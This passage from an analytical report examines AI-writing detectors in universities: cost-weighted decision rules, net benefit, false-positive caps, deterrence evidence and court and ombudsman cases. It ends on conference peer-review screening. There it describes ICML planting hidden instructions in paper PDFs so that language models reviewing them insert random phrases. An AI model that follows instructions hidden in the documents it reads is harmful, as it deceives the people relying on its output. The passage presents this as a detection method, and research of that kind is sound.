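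| Equal | 50% | 99 | 9 | 2.3 |
| 9 times | 90% | 891 | 81 | 21 |
| 99 times | 99% | 9,801 | 891 | 231 |

At a 10% base rate, the detector with a likelihood ratio of 90 is just good enough if a false flag is 9 times as bad as a miss. If a false flag is 99 times as bad, the detector would need a likelihood ratio of 891, which at the same 90% sensitivity means a false-positive rate of about 0.1%.

The same flag can therefore justify a mild response but not a severe one. Brown University's *AI Detection and Limitations* recommends using scores as conversation starters. A conversation burdens an honest student much less than a hearing does, and it can produce new evidence before anyone considers a penalty.

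A detector score of 99% meets a required probability of 99% only if the score is a calibrated probability for the base rate in that class. Vickers and colleagues illustrate the problem with a medical model whose predicted risks are all ten times too low. The model would still rank patients correctly, but a patient with a 40% risk would hear that it was 4% and might refuse a biopsy he needed.

### Net benefit

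The decision rule applies to a single flag. To judge a test over a whole group of patients, Vickers and Elkin introduced a measure called net benefit in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). For detectors, the formula is

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

Here n is the number of essays checked, TP is the number of correct flags, FP is the number of false flags, and p is the required probability from the decision rule. The factor p/(1 − p) equals C_FP/C_miss, so it weights each false flag by its harm relative to that of a miss.

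Suppose a detector with 90% sensitivity checks 10,000 essays, of which AI wrote 1,000:

| Use | False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Weight of each false flag | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild label (p = 0.5) | 1% | 900 | 90 | 1 | +0.08 |
| Severe penalty (p = 0.99) | 1% | 900 | 90 | 99 | −0.80 |
| Severe penalty (p = 0.99) | 0.01% | 900 | 0.9 | 99 | +0.08 |

Net benefit is measured in correct flags per essay checked. A net benefit of +0.08 is equivalent to 8 correct flags and no false ones in every 100 essays. The highest possible value is the base rate, here 0.10, which only a perfect detector would reach. At −0.80, the detector's net harm equals that of missing 80 AI essays in every 100 checked, even though only 10 of those 100 are AI-generated. Using no detector has a net benefit of zero, so the university in the second row would do better without one.

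Net benefit can also settle where to put the threshold. For the 1,000 invented essays in the report's first threshold table, the results are:

| Threshold | Correct flags | False flags | Net benefit if errors are equally bad | If a false flag is 9 times as bad | If 99 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 196 | 80 | 0.12 | −0.52 | −7.72 |
| 0.50 | 190 | 32 | 0.16 | −0.10 | −2.98 |
| 0.75 | 180 | 8 | 0.17 | 0.11 | −0.61 |
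| 0.95 | 160 | 2 | 0.16 | 0.14 | −0.04 |

Raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.95 means the detector flags six fewer honest students but misses 20 more AI essays. The change is worthwhile if a false flag is more than 3.3 times as bad as a miss. If a false flag is more than 80 times as bad, none of the four settings is better than switching the detector off.

A university often needs only a rough range for these ratios. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* acknowledges that the gains and losses are usually impossible to measure, even in medicine. In this example, 0.95 is the best of the four thresholds for any ratio between 3.3 and 80, so two professors who put the ratio at 5 and 50 would choose the same threshold. For this reason, Vickers and Elkin's method plots net benefit over a range of required probabilities.

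### A cap on false flags

Jabarian and Imas propose a different approach that they call a policy cap, described in Chicago Booth Review's *How Institutions Can Avoid Making False Claims of AI Use*. An institution first decides the highest false-positive rate it will accept, such as 0.5%. It then sets each detector's threshold to meet that limit and checks whether the miss rate is acceptable. When comparing several detectors, it can choose the one with the lowest miss rate.

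Jabarian and Imas applied several caps to the passages from their 2025 test. The ranges below run from the AI model whose text each detector caught most often to the one it caught least often:

| Detector | Misses with a 0.01% cap | With a 0.5% cap | With a 1% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 1% to 2.1% | 0.1% to 0.4% | 0.05% to 0.3% |
| Originality.ai | 7% to 51% | 0.8% to 23% | 0.4% to 14% |
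| GPTZero | 100% | 100% | 0.2% to 2.9% |
| RoBERTa (open source) | 100% | over 99% | over 99% |

A 0.5% cap on false positives allows a detector to flag at most 9 of the 1,992 human passages. GPTZero flagged roughly 14, and their scores were so high that it could meet the cap only by flagging nothing. About five passages therefore reduced the share of AI text it caught from at least 97% to zero. A later version would have met the same cap on the admissions essays, at least on the strictest reading of its verdicts.

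The results for the 0.01% cap deserve little weight. With 1,992 human passages, a single false flag produces a rate of 0.05%. Pangram had that rate under the 0.01% cap, five times the limit. Jabarian and Imas also used the same passages to set the thresholds and measure the errors, and a detector that just meets a cap on one sample may exceed it on another.

An institution can choose a cap without knowing the base rate or putting a number on either kind of harm. A cap also limits the risk to each honest writer, however many other people use AI. Net benefit does not limit that risk. If AI wrote 70% of the essays and a false flag were 9 times as bad as a miss, a detector with 90% sensitivity could flag up to 23% of honest essays and still have a positive net benefit.

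However, a cap on the false positive rate doesn't reflect how much good the flags do. Suppose a detector has 90% sensitivity and exactly meets a 0.5% cap. If AI wrote 1,000 of 10,000 essays, the detector makes 900 correct flags and 45 false ones. If AI wrote only 10 of them, it makes 9 correct flags and about 50 false ones, so it would be hard to defend responding to a flag with anything harsher than a conversation.

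Choosing the threshold with the fewest misses can also push the false-positive rate up to the cap while catching few additional AI essays. In Jabarian and Imas's data, loosening Pangram's cap from 0.01% to 0.5% raised its measured false-positive rate from 0.05% to 0.5%. Among 10,000 essays of which AI wrote 1,000, that would add about 40 false flags and catch 8 to 18 more AI essays. The looser cap would therefore do more harm than good even if a false flag is no worse than a miss. A university would do better to choose the threshold with the highest net benefit among those that meet the cap.

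Jabarian and Imas recommend a strict cap on false positives in education, partly so that detectors rarely flag writing that students have corrected with tools such as Grammarly. A cap that covers only unaided writing may not achieve this. The test on published abstracts showed that a detector can pass every original and still flag most of the lightly edited versions.

The cap on false accusations also has to specify whether it applies per essay or per student, since an honest student's risk of being accused grows with every essay she submits. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026) recommends fixing the tolerated rate of false accusations before any cases come up. That would stop a panel from adjusting its standard to suit a particular student.

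### What belongs in each cost

The harm to the accused student is usually the largest part of C_FP, and it depends on what the university does after a flag. Suppose an investigation is 5 times as bad for an honest student as a miss is for the university, and a wrongful penalty is 200 times as bad. If hearings clear 90% of honest students, the average harm of a false flag is 5 + 0.1 × 200 = 25 times that of a miss. Without hearings, it would be at least 200 times.

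Staff time is a cost of every flag that someone investigates, including the correct ones. If an investigation costs T, the decision rule becomes

act only if q > (C_FP + T) / (C_FP + C_miss)

If a false flag is 9 times as bad as a miss and the work of investigating is half as bad as a miss, the required probability rises from 90% to 95%. If the work is as bad as the miss it would prevent, no flag is worth pursuing. This can happen with small assignments. In *To Police or to Guide* (2026), an interview study of computer science instructors, one instructor said she had time to submit only 25% of reported cases to the student conduct office. She checked code line by line and replayed recordings of students' work that could last hours.

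Software fees hardly matter by comparison. Jabarian and Imas put the cost per correctly flagged AI passage at 2.3 cents for Pangram and 5.7 cents for GPTZero, but their formula leaves out the fees for checking human passages. If AI wrote a tenth of the passages, including those fees would make the cost per correct flag about ten times higher, which is still under a dollar.

Detectors also harm some writers they never flag. One student in Stephenson and Armstrong's survey described "the anxiety of avoiding certain words in essays", and another, who had never used AI to write an assignment, worried constantly about detection. According to Times Higher Education's *Fear of being flagged by AI detectors drives stress among students*, students who had used AI only a few times were more likely to feel stressed about accusations than regular users. This anxiety can also damage students' trust in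 their teachers.

These costs don't belong in C_FP, because they arise even if every flag is correct. Vickers and colleagues subtract the harm of the test itself from its net benefit, and a university could do the same. In the example with a mild label, the net benefit was 0.08 and people wrote 90% of the essays. If checking an honest essay harmed its writer a tenth as much as a miss harms the university, the average harm would be 0.09 per essay, which is more than the benefit.

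Some honest writers do more than avoid a few words. *AI Detection Pushed My Students to Use AI* (Maye, 2026) describes a student who had heard that em dashes set off detectors and began running her own writing through AI tools to see whether it would pass. Techdirt (2026) compares this to the story of a colonial bounty on dead cobras in India, which led people to breed cobras. One student's case doesn't show how common the behaviour is.

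Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026), in *LLM Detection as an Intervention*, show mathematically how a detector could increase AI use. In their model, each writer decides how much of the work to give to AI and how much to edit the result to avoid a flag, weighing the quality of the work against the effort of writing and editing and the penalty for being flagged. Suppose AI improves a student's arguments but makes her prose stilted. Without a detector, she limits her use of AI to keep the prose readable. If a detector forces her to edit out the stilted phrases anyway, she may as well take more of the arguments from AI.

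The model also allows the opposite response, in which a writer uses AI less and produces worse work because she gives up help that had improved it. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that such writers can exist under certain conditions, but not that they are common. Under the model, words that detectors penalise should become more frequent when AI arrives and less frequent once people start looking for them. The researchers found this pattern in the abstracts of research papers, which gives the prediction some support.

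C_miss includes the unearned grade and its effects on other people. J-PAL's summary of a plagiarism study, *Student Plagiarism and Rational Ignorance in the United States*, lists lower grades for honest students and less valuable qualifications for every graduate. The student who cheated also learns less. One instructor in *To Police or to Guide* had students who struggled with simple variable assignments and seemed to have cheated their way through earlier courses.

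The harm of a miss also depends on how much the work counts. Another instructor in the study gave 65% of the marks to exams and 30% to programming assignments, so that students would gain little by misusing AI at home. Because a miss on such an assignment does less harm, a flag has to be more reliable to justify the same penalty.

### Does detection deter people from using AI?

A detector could do good without flagging anyone, if students avoid forbidden AI use for fear of being caught. The size of this effect depends on how much AI use raises a student's risk of punishment. If every flag led to the same penalty, the added risk would be the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, or 89 percentage points for a detector with rates of 90% and 1%. If staff had time to pursue only a quarter of the flags, it would be about 22 points. False flags also weaken deterrence, because they expose students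 to punishment even when they don't use AI.

No published experiment seems to have measured whether an AI detector backed by real penalties reduces forbidden AI use. The closest is Tabach's *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), in which 21 volunteers wrote short opinion pieces with a chatbot available. Tabach warned 12 of them that a detector would scan their work. Both groups copied the chatbot almost word for word, with the warned writers averaging 0.953 and the others 0.978 on a scale where 1 means an exact copy. But the volunteers were allowed to use AI and faced no penalty, so they had little reason to stop.

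Tabach then asked 251 people to compare pairs of these texts and pick the one a human had written. They picked the warned writer's text 54% of the time. He treats the 1,999 comparisons as independent, but they involve only 41 texts, so a few unusually natural writers in the warned group could explain the difference.

Research on whether older plagiarism software deters plagiarism is mixed. Tabach cites a study of medical students in which plagiarism fell from 21% to 2% across successive cohorts after software and penalties were introduced. In another study Tabach cites, from the University of Botswana, a warning about Turnitin reduced plagiarism from 20.5% to 16.2%. Times Higher Education's *Use of Turnitin software does not deter cheating, study finds* describes two experiments by Youmans. Four students clearly plagiarised, all of whom he had warned about the software. But he had warned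 everyone in the second experiment, so that count is weak evidence about the effect of a warning.

The strongest of these studies is a randomised trial by Dee and Jacob with 28 American university classes in 2007. Half the classes had to complete an online tutorial on plagiarism. According to J-PAL, 1.3% of their papers contained plagiarism, compared with 3.3% in the other classes. Students who had taken the tutorial knew more about plagiarism but didn't think they were more likely to be caught, so they probably changed their behaviour because they understood the rules better.

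Even a clear effect in these studies might not carry over to AI detection. Plagiarism software can show the copied source, which makes an accusation easy to check, and a student knows how to avoid a match. A student who wants to hide AI use can run the text through a humanizer. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* warns that detection may then punish people who use AI legitimately while determined cheats escape.

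Surveys show that students think about detection, but they don't show that it stops cheating. Stephenson and Armstrong found that 42% of British students were less likely to use AI because they feared an accusation of cheating, down from 53% a year earlier. Some of them may have been avoiding uses their universities allow. Over the same year, the share who had put AI text directly into assessed work rose from 8% to 12%. In a survey by Copyleaks (2026), which sells a detector, 73% of students said that knowing about detectors changed how they used AI, which could mean that they used it less or hid it better.

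Simply prohibiting AI may also reduce its use somewhat. According to Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds*, 67% of AI users at Edinburgh Napier University said they wouldn't use it on an assessment if told not to. Students have a reason to give that answer whether or not it's true, so the true share may be lower.

Deterrence would have to be very strong to justify severe penalties based on an unreliable detector. Suppose the detector with a 1% false-positive rate had reduced the share of AI essays from 50% to 10%. Counting each deterred essay as a prevented miss adds 0.40 to the net benefit, but if a false flag is 99 times as bad as a miss, the net benefit would still be −0.40.

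### Is any false accusation acceptable?

Penn argues in *AI Detectors and the Hidden Cost of False Accusations* that when the stakes are high, the only acceptable rate of false accusations is zero. He calculates that a false-positive rate of 0.02% would affect 1.2% of honest students who submit 60 pieces of work a year, or about 200,000 American students. He assumes that universities scan every piece of work, including exams, that no student uses AI, and that every flag leads to a severe penalty. These assumptions make his estimate an upper limit, but even a small fraction of it would be many students.

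Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, argues that any useful detector that sees only one text must make some false accusations, because the assessor doesn't know how each student normally writes. The total variation distance (TV) between a student's writing and AI text limits how far the detector's sensitivity can exceed her false-positive rate. If TV is 0.85 for one student, a detector that catches 90% of AI text must flag at least 5% of her honest essays. The argument doesn't show how many students write this much like an AI, and it sets no minimum false-positive rate at this sensitivity for students with a TV above 0.9.

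Refusing to accept any false accusation makes C_FP infinite in the decision rule, so a text can be flagged only when it is 100% certain to be AI-generated. No evidence meets that standard, not even invented sources, a suspicious version history or a failed interview. A university that applied it consistently would have to stop punishing misconduct.

Without detectors, teachers would still suspect people of using AI, and they make mistakes too. The university lecturers in the test described earlier mistook 36% of human texts for AI, although they had to judge every text and might not have acted on weak suspicions in a real course. Informal rules can be just as unreliable. One instructor in *To Police or to Guide* banned any code that the class hadn't covered and marked down half the class on the first assignment, suspecting that many had used AI. The study points out that such a rule also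 penalises students who learned the code elsewhere.

Whether detection software leads to more accusations depends on how staff use it. Critics can argue that it does, because it checks every essay while a teacher questions only a few. Suppose teachers suspect 200 of 10,000 honest essays because the writing sounds like a chatbot's, and a detector flags 100 of the 10,000, including 10 of those 200. If staff pursue every suspicion and every flag, the number of honest students under investigation rises from 200 to 290. If they check only the essays they already suspect, and drop the case when there is no flag, the number falls to 10, but they miss any AI essay that no teacher suspected.

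*AI Detection Tools in Higher Education* (2026), by a committee at Boise State University, makes a more moderate case against detectors than Penn's. The committee advised against adopting them because they add too little value given their limitations. This judgment about net benefit could change if false-positive rates fell. In the example above, a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.01% would add at most one honest student to the 200, even if staff ran it on every essay and pursued every flag.

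## Using detectors to accuse students

A false flag does most of its harm when a university acts on it. Several people usually handle a case after the detector scores the work and before the university imposes a penalty. Any of them could stop a mistake, but only by looking for new evidence instead of deferring to the score.

### From a score to a penalty

Many universities get the score from Turnitin. The company still puts its false-positive rate under 1% for documents it scores at 20% AI or more, and shows only an asterisk for scores from 1% to 19%. Before each update, it checks this rate on over 700,000 academic papers written before ChatGPT, though today's coursework may differ from them.

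Turnitin accepts some misses to keep false flags rare, so it warns that a document scored at 50% could contain as much as 65% AI writing. In October 2026 it updated its English detector to better handle transitions between human and AI text, but the newest AI models on its list of detectable models came out in March. Turnitin tells instructors not to act on the score alone and leaves decisions about misconduct to them. Students can't see the report unless an instructor shares it.

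Washington State University's *Detecting and Reporting Misconduct Related to Generative AI* describes what happened next at one university while it still used the detector:

| Step | Who can stop an error | What that person or body decides |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The instructor, by looking further or ignoring it | No standard of proof applies yet |
| Instructor's decision | The instructor, after trying to meet the student | Whether a violation is more likely than not |
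| Report to the conduct office | The student, by appealing | Whether to contest the finding |
| Hearing | The Academic Integrity Hearing Board | Whether the evidence supports the finding (a detector result alone can't) |

If the student doesn't appeal, the instructor may be the only person who weighs the evidence. Whoever sets the penalty can reduce the harm from a mistake but usually doesn't reconsider whether the student is guilty. After the university's appeals, a student may be able to go to an ombudsman or a court, which will mostly look at whether the university acted fairly.

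An invented example shows how much these steps could help. Suppose a detector with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate checks 10,000 essays, of which AI wrote 1,000. It flags 900 of the AI essays and 90 of the human ones. Instructors then talk to every flagged student and drop the case against 60% of the honest students and 20% of those who used AI, which leaves 36 honest students and 720 who used AI. If hearings clear half of the remaining honest students and a tenth of the remaining AI users, the university punishes 18 honest students and 648 who used AI. Honest students make up 9% of those flagged but under 3% of those punished. If everyone simply trusts the score, the university punishes all 90 honest students, even if several officials must approve each penalty.

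### Washington State University drops its detector

In February 2026, Washington State University cancelled its contract for Turnitin's AI detector in the middle of a term. In *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, its vice provost Bill Davis (2026) told instructors that the university did so because the detector was probably producing many false flags, students were increasingly distressed and angry about false accusations, and students couldn't see the report in time to raise a problem with their instructor first.

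Davis estimated the false flags by multiplying the 148,547 assessments that the university had run through Turnitin in autumn 2024 by 1%, which gives about 1,485. Like Vanderbilt's estimate of 750, this assumes that people wrote every paper. If AI wrote 30% of them, about 104,000 were human-written and the estimate falls to about 1,040.

That is still a lot of students to wrongly suspect in one term. But neither figure shows what share of the flags were wrong. Davis doesn't report how many papers Turnitin flagged, a number that would have put an upper limit on that share.

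His other statistic comes from the hearing board, which found students "not responsible" in 33% of its AI-use cases between 2023 and 2025 because the instructor had submitted a detector result with no other evidence. This figure measures how often instructors brought weak cases, not the detector's false-positive rate. Suppose the board cleared students for this reason in 100 of 300 cases. Even if AI had written 90 of those 100 essays, the board would still have been right to clear all 100 students under the university's rules.

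The figure also covers only cases that reached the board. A student who accepted an instructor's finding based on a score alone wouldn't be counted, whether she was guilty or not. The 33% does show that many instructors ignored the ban on relying on a detector alone, and that the board enforced it, though only after each of those students had been through an accusation and a hearing.

Some faculty objected to the cancellation. A post in WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* complained that the university had not warned or consulted them. It pointed out that much of the university's case for cancelling was based on a use of the software that the university already prohibited. Some instructors had treated a flag as a reason to compare the essay with the student's earlier work or to look for firmer evidence. The post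 also asked how the university had measured student distress, and what would replace the detector in writing-heavy online courses. Meanwhile, the university was buying more AI products and encouraging people to use them.

The senate replied that the contract's renewal date had determined the timing, and conceded that faculty should have had more notice. It cited student complaints and the example of other universities, but gave no data on distress. It also said that faculty generally don't rely on a detector alone. That can be true even though a third of the board's AI cases failed because they relied only on a detector, since the board sees a small and unusual selection of cases.

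The objection about misuse is good, because a university could have kept the detector and rejected unsupported reports before they reached a hearing. Cancelling the contract also doesn't end false suspicion. Davis himself notes that even expert human readers can have a higher false-positive rate than Turnitin. And instructors who still want a detector may paste essays into free ones with unknown error rates. Davis warns that this could violate students' privacy.

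### What courts and ombudsmen have decided

In November 2024, Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, submitted an essay he had worked on with a university tutor. Turnitin scored it as 100% AI-generated. His professor gave it a zero and reported him. Newby denied using AI, and his parents ran the essay through two other detectors, which put the chance of AI writing at 0%.

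Adelphi's academic integrity officer then notified Newby that the professor had found him responsible. The next day the professor told Newby that he had expected the officer's team to make its own decision. The same officer rejected Newby's appeal, saying that a group of faculty had found the professor's evidence sufficient.

Justice Randy Sue Marber (2026), in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record. Marber held that the professor's email undermined the accusation. Adelphi had also denied Newby an adviser, failed to consider the other two detectors' results, and let one official decide both the case and the appeal. Marber did not decide whether Newby had used AI, although CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reported that the court had found he had not.

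The two clean results couldn't have settled the question either, since nobody established how often those detectors miss AI text. The professor claimed in a report that Newby had admitted using Grammarly, which Newby disputed. Turnitin says its detector mostly doesn't flag Grammarly's grammar corrections but will probably flag text from Grammarly's generative features. Asking Newby which features he had used, if any, would have been more informative than running a third detector.

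In England and Wales, students can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the ombudsman for higher education. Of five AI cases it has summarised, it upheld two complaints, partly upheld one and rejected one, and the fifth ended in a settlement. These cases show how universities get decisions wrong, but the OIA chose which ones to publish, so they don't show how often this happens.

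The OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) describes a case in which a Turnitin flag led to a viva, an oral exam on the submitted work. The university gave the student a mark of zero for not showing a good understanding of the work. But it hadn't shared its evidence beforehand, and the student said the work was hard to remember after so much time. In another case, the OIA found that a panel had recorded the student as admitting to using AI to translate and paraphrase, when the transcript showed that the student had only mentioned using Google to find synonyms. The panel also hadn't considered whether the detector might be less reliable for second-language writers.

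In a third case, an autistic student had already been cleared once after the same software flagged an earlier essay. The university gave the new essay a zero without properly considering the student's plans and notes. After the OIA upheld the student's complaint, the university reconsidered the case and decided there had been no misconduct.

In its *Casework note*, the OIA expects the university to prove misconduct on the balance of probabilities; the student doesn't have to disprove it. The university should also share any detector report, weigh the software's limitations, ask for notes and drafts, and explain why a lighter penalty wouldn't be enough. These expectations don't ban detectors, but mainly require universities to treat a score as evidence that a student can respond to.

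The highest education court in the Netherlands, the Council of State, requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, a much stricter standard than the balance of probabilities. Its three AI rulings in summer 2026 depended on faulty references, which people can check. Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* (2026) reports that in one case the judge searched online for three sources the university had assumed AI had invented, and found a matching source for each. The student had admitted that ChatGPT introduced errors when it reorganised his bibliography. The judge cleared him of fraud but considered this carelessness, for which he should lose marks.

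The other two students lost. According to Erasmus Magazine's *AI in thesis is not always fraud, rules highest education court*, one had ChatGPT compile her bibliographies and hadn't properly declared it. The other denied using AI and blamed poor notes for her errors, but the judge couldn't find those errors in the notes she submitted. The court had no conclusive proof against her but decided that fraud was the best explanation. A court can therefore establish AI misconduct even under a strict standard of proof.

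Ali reports in *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master’s programme* that a Dubai court also upheld a master's student's dismissal over an AI-written thesis, citing fabricated references.

### What an accusation costs a student

An accusation can do lasting damage even when the university clears the student. Bergin (2025), in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*, describes a final-year nursing student at Australian Catholic University who waited six months for the university to clear her. While she applied for graduate jobs, her transcript was marked "results withheld", which she believes contributed to her not getting one. Other students said staff had asked for their internet search histories, a practice the university says it has stopped.

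Internal documents showed nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals at the university in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university called these figures "substantially overstated". It also said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, including any in which Turnitin's detector was the only evidence. But Bergin found emails and documents suggesting that the university regularly relied on Turnitin's report alone. If the referral figure is roughly right, about 1,500 cases were dismissed, some after months of waiting. Not all the referrals were false accusations, and a dismissal doesn't prove innocence. The university stopped using the detector in March 2025.

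A student at the University of Melbourne learned of an allegation four months after submitting an essay. The evidence was inconsistent referencing and a Turnitin score above 50%. The student told Farrago's *The Algorithm on Trial* that the hearing lasted about five minutes and consisted of one question, which was whether there was any reason the writing might have come up as AI-generated. An honest student can't be expected to know why a detector flagged their work. The university dropped the allegation a week later.

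Penalties add to the harm. A university can give a zero for an essay or fail the student for the whole course. *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* (Wallace, 2026) describes a University of Houston-Downtown student who was failed for a course and won an appeal in October 2026. A mild penalty can also make a later false flag more dangerous. Newby's penalty was a plagiarism workshop, but his parents learned that a second offence could mean expulsion.

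A student who sued the University of Michigan over a penalty for AI use can't do so anonymously, according to Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026). Going to court to clear her name could therefore publicly link her to an accusation of cheating.

### Why some universities keep a detector

Students do submit a lot of AI text. UTS's *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (2026) reports Turnitin data in which 10% of "these submissions" were more than 80% AI-written. If "these submissions" means all assignments, a 1% false-positive rate could explain at most a tenth of those above 80%. If it means only assignments with some AI writing, that rate could explain at most about a fifth. Either way, AI probably wrote much of the text in most of those assignments. UTS points out that some students may have had permission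 to use AI, so the figure doesn't measure cheating.

When nobody detects forbidden AI use, honest students compete for grades with people who did less of the work. Markers can also use a detector to choose which essays to investigate. One Melbourne tutor told Farrago that markers get paid for 30 minutes per essay, while properly investigating whether AI wrote one takes about two hours. At that rate, investigating all 500 essays in a large course would take 1,000 hours. If AI wrote 50 of them, a detector with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate would flag about 50 essays, including 45 of the AI-written ones. Investigating only the flagged essays would take about 100 hours.

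Melbourne has kept Turnitin's detector for this purpose. Under its policy, staff cannot make an allegation on the score alone and must consider other evidence first. The students' union thinks that training and reforms in 2025 improved matters, after a period in which many allegations rested on the score alone. The University of Adelaide's *Beyond the gut feeling* (2025) similarly groups the AI score with other clues, such as sudden changes of font, that might justify a discussion with the student. Lakehead University's *Use of AI Detection Tools in Academic Integrity Investigations* is more restrictive, and would allow a detector only as a supplement to more reliable evidence.

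In 2023, when Turnitin's AI detector was new, almost 98% of institutions that used Turnitin had turned it on, according to Campus Technology's *Turnitin AI Detection Rates* (2023). Many have since turned it off. The California State University system was still paying an extra $163,000 for it in 2025, Local News Matters reported.

Mount Royal University's *Advisory* (2026), from a Canadian working group, recommends disabling Turnitin's AI detector and lists several universities that did so or never enabled it. The University of Waterloo dropped it in September 2025 after the detector flagged human-written text as 100% AI in the university's own tests. The University of British Columbia never enabled it, partly because instructors and students can't check the result. Colorado State University's *Why you can’t find Turnitin’s AI Writing Detection tool* raised the same objection when the detector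 launched, since an AI report, unlike a plagiarism report, shows no matching source.

Much of Mount Royal's evidence on accuracy dates from 2023 and 2024. For example, it cites a test in which Turnitin's accuracy on AI text fell from 50% to 7.9% after simple changes. Turnitin has since added detection of disguised text, so a current test might give a very different result. But the objection that nobody can check a flag would apply even to a much more accurate detector.

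### Universities rarely learn who wrote the essay

A hospital can often check a suspicious scan with a biopsy, but a university usually has no comparable way to check a detector's result. Bassett and colleagues argue that nobody can verify these results on real coursework, because no independent record shows who wrote it. This goes a little too far, since a saved chat log or a genuine watermark match can sometimes establish where a text came from. But most cases lack such evidence, so a university can't simply count its detector's mistakes.

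Findings of guilt are a poor measure of a detector's accuracy. Suppose a detector flags 100 students, of whom 70 used AI. If a panel that trusts the score finds 95 of them guilty, the university might conclude that 95% of the flags were right. A panel that clears every student unless there is other evidence against them would make the same detector look much worse than it is. Unflagged essays rarely reach a panel, so the university doesn't learn about most of the AI-written essays the detector misses.

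Confessions are also weak evidence that a detector is right. Bassett and colleagues compare using them to validate a detector with believing in horoscopes that sometimes come true, and suggest that some students confess under duress. An honest student might well accept a warning rather than risk a zero. In the OIA case involving synonyms, the panel recorded a confession that the student never made.

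A voluntary and specific confession is good evidence about the student who made it. In the complaint that the OIA rejected, the student hadn't declared using AI to help write a dissertation but had told examiners about it. Confessions are a less reliable way for a university to measure its detector's accuracy. Suppose 90 of 100 flagged students used AI, and 54 of them confess, along with one of the 10 who didn't use it. The university would see 55 confessions and 45 denials, and couldn't tell from those numbers that only 9 of the 45 students who denied it were honest.

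An audit of old coursework avoids this problem when measuring the detector's false-positive rate, but it doesn't test how staff respond to a flag. To test that, a university could have students write some essays under supervision, attach invented high detector scores to them, and mix them in with staff's practice cases. The share of these essays that staff judge to be AI-written would show how much they defer to a score.

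### From private feedback to sole proof

A detector does the least direct harm when only the student sees the result. She could then save her drafts or talk to her instructor before submitting. Davis complained that Turnitin's design prevents this. However, a student who did use AI could keep rewriting until the flag disappeared, and an honest student might make her prose worse to avoid being flagged. The instructor would also learn less from a later check, because the students most determined to avoid a flag would already have removed it.

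A flag can be a useful reason to start a conversation even if it has a substantial chance of being wrong. The instructor should ask how the student developed the argument and chose the sources, which she can explain if she did the work. It must also be possible to settle the matter in that conversation. If the student must first hand over her search history or wait months for a meeting, she is already suffering much of the harm of an accusation.

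A hearing panel has to decide how much a flag adds to the other evidence. If a flag is right 48% of the time, as in the earlier example with a 1% base rate, an independent clue that is only twice as common among students who used AI as among those who didn't raises the probability to 65%. This is a counterexample to Bassett and colleagues' claim that no combination of detector results, stylistic clues, missing drafts and confessions under pressure can make misconduct more likely than not. Their warning is still useful because many of these clues aren't independent of the flag. Drafts have also become weaker evidence in either direction, since AI agents can now produce a convincing revision history.

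Fabricated references are stronger evidence, but they also need checking. In another OIA case, a university relied heavily on fake references in a flagged essay without explaining why it had rejected the student's earlier drafts and list of correct sources. It later agreed to reconsider. Bassett and colleagues argue that submitting fabricated references is misconduct whoever invented them, so a university needn't prove AI use. The Dutch ruling on the reorganised bibliography shows that a court may disagree when the references were originally real.

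Turnitin and the universities that keep its detector all reject using a flag as sole proof, though some staff have done it anyway. Bassett and colleagues also quote a college that investigates any paper scoring 25% or more. This is less extreme than treating a flag as proof, but the score still determines who comes under suspicion.

A better detector would weaken the statistical objection to using a flag as the only proof. With 90% sensitivity, a false-positive rate of 0.01% and a base rate of 10%, 99.9% of flags would be correct. A student could still belong to a group with a much higher false-positive rate, or be falsely flagged once in dozens of essays. A panel that looked only at the score could also punish a student for AI editing that the course allowed.

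## Screening manuscripts, peer reviews and published writing

A conference can decide how much AI help to allow before anyone submits work, whereas universities often argue about this afterwards. In 2026 two large machine-learning conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, set such rules and rejected hundreds of papers for breaking them. ICML searched peer reviews for phrases it had planted, while one NeurIPS track ran a classifier on the papers.

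### ICML's hidden phrases

ICML had two policies on reviewers' use of language models. Policy A banned all use, while Policy B allowed reviewers to use the models to understand a paper and to polish a review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, reports that the conference put reviewers under Policy A only if they had chosen it or had said they would accept either policy.

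The organisers then hid an instruction in the PDF of every submitted paper, where a language model would read it but a person wouldn't see it. The instruction was to include two phrases in the review. The organisers drew these at random for each paper from a dictionary of 170,000 phrases, so the chance of drawing any given pair was below one in ten billion. A reviewer who gave the PDF to a chatbot and pasted in the answer would probably submit both phrases without noticing.

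ICML found 795 such reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers under Policy A. It deleted the reviews and dismissed the 51 reviewers who had used a language model in more than half of their reviews. The 506 reviewers included 398 "reciprocal reviewers", whose own submissions depended on their reviewing. ICML rejected the 497 papers tied to them, about 2% of all submissions.

### How random assignment limits false flags

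The method comes from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). In one version, the hidden instruction asks for an invented citation, such as "Smith et al. (2019)", at the start of the review. The organisers draw the citation from 109,989 possibilities (9,999 surnames and 11 years) without knowing what the reviewer will write. If a human reviewer happens to open with one of these citations, the chance that it matches the one drawn for that paper is therefore 1 in 109,989. The chance is the same for each review, even if the reviewer opens every one with the same citation.

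If the planted phrase can appear anywhere, a long human review may contain several of the candidates, and each gives chance another opportunity. Rao and colleagues therefore don't flag a review that contains more than k of them. With W candidates in all, this guarantees that

false-positive rate ≤ k / W

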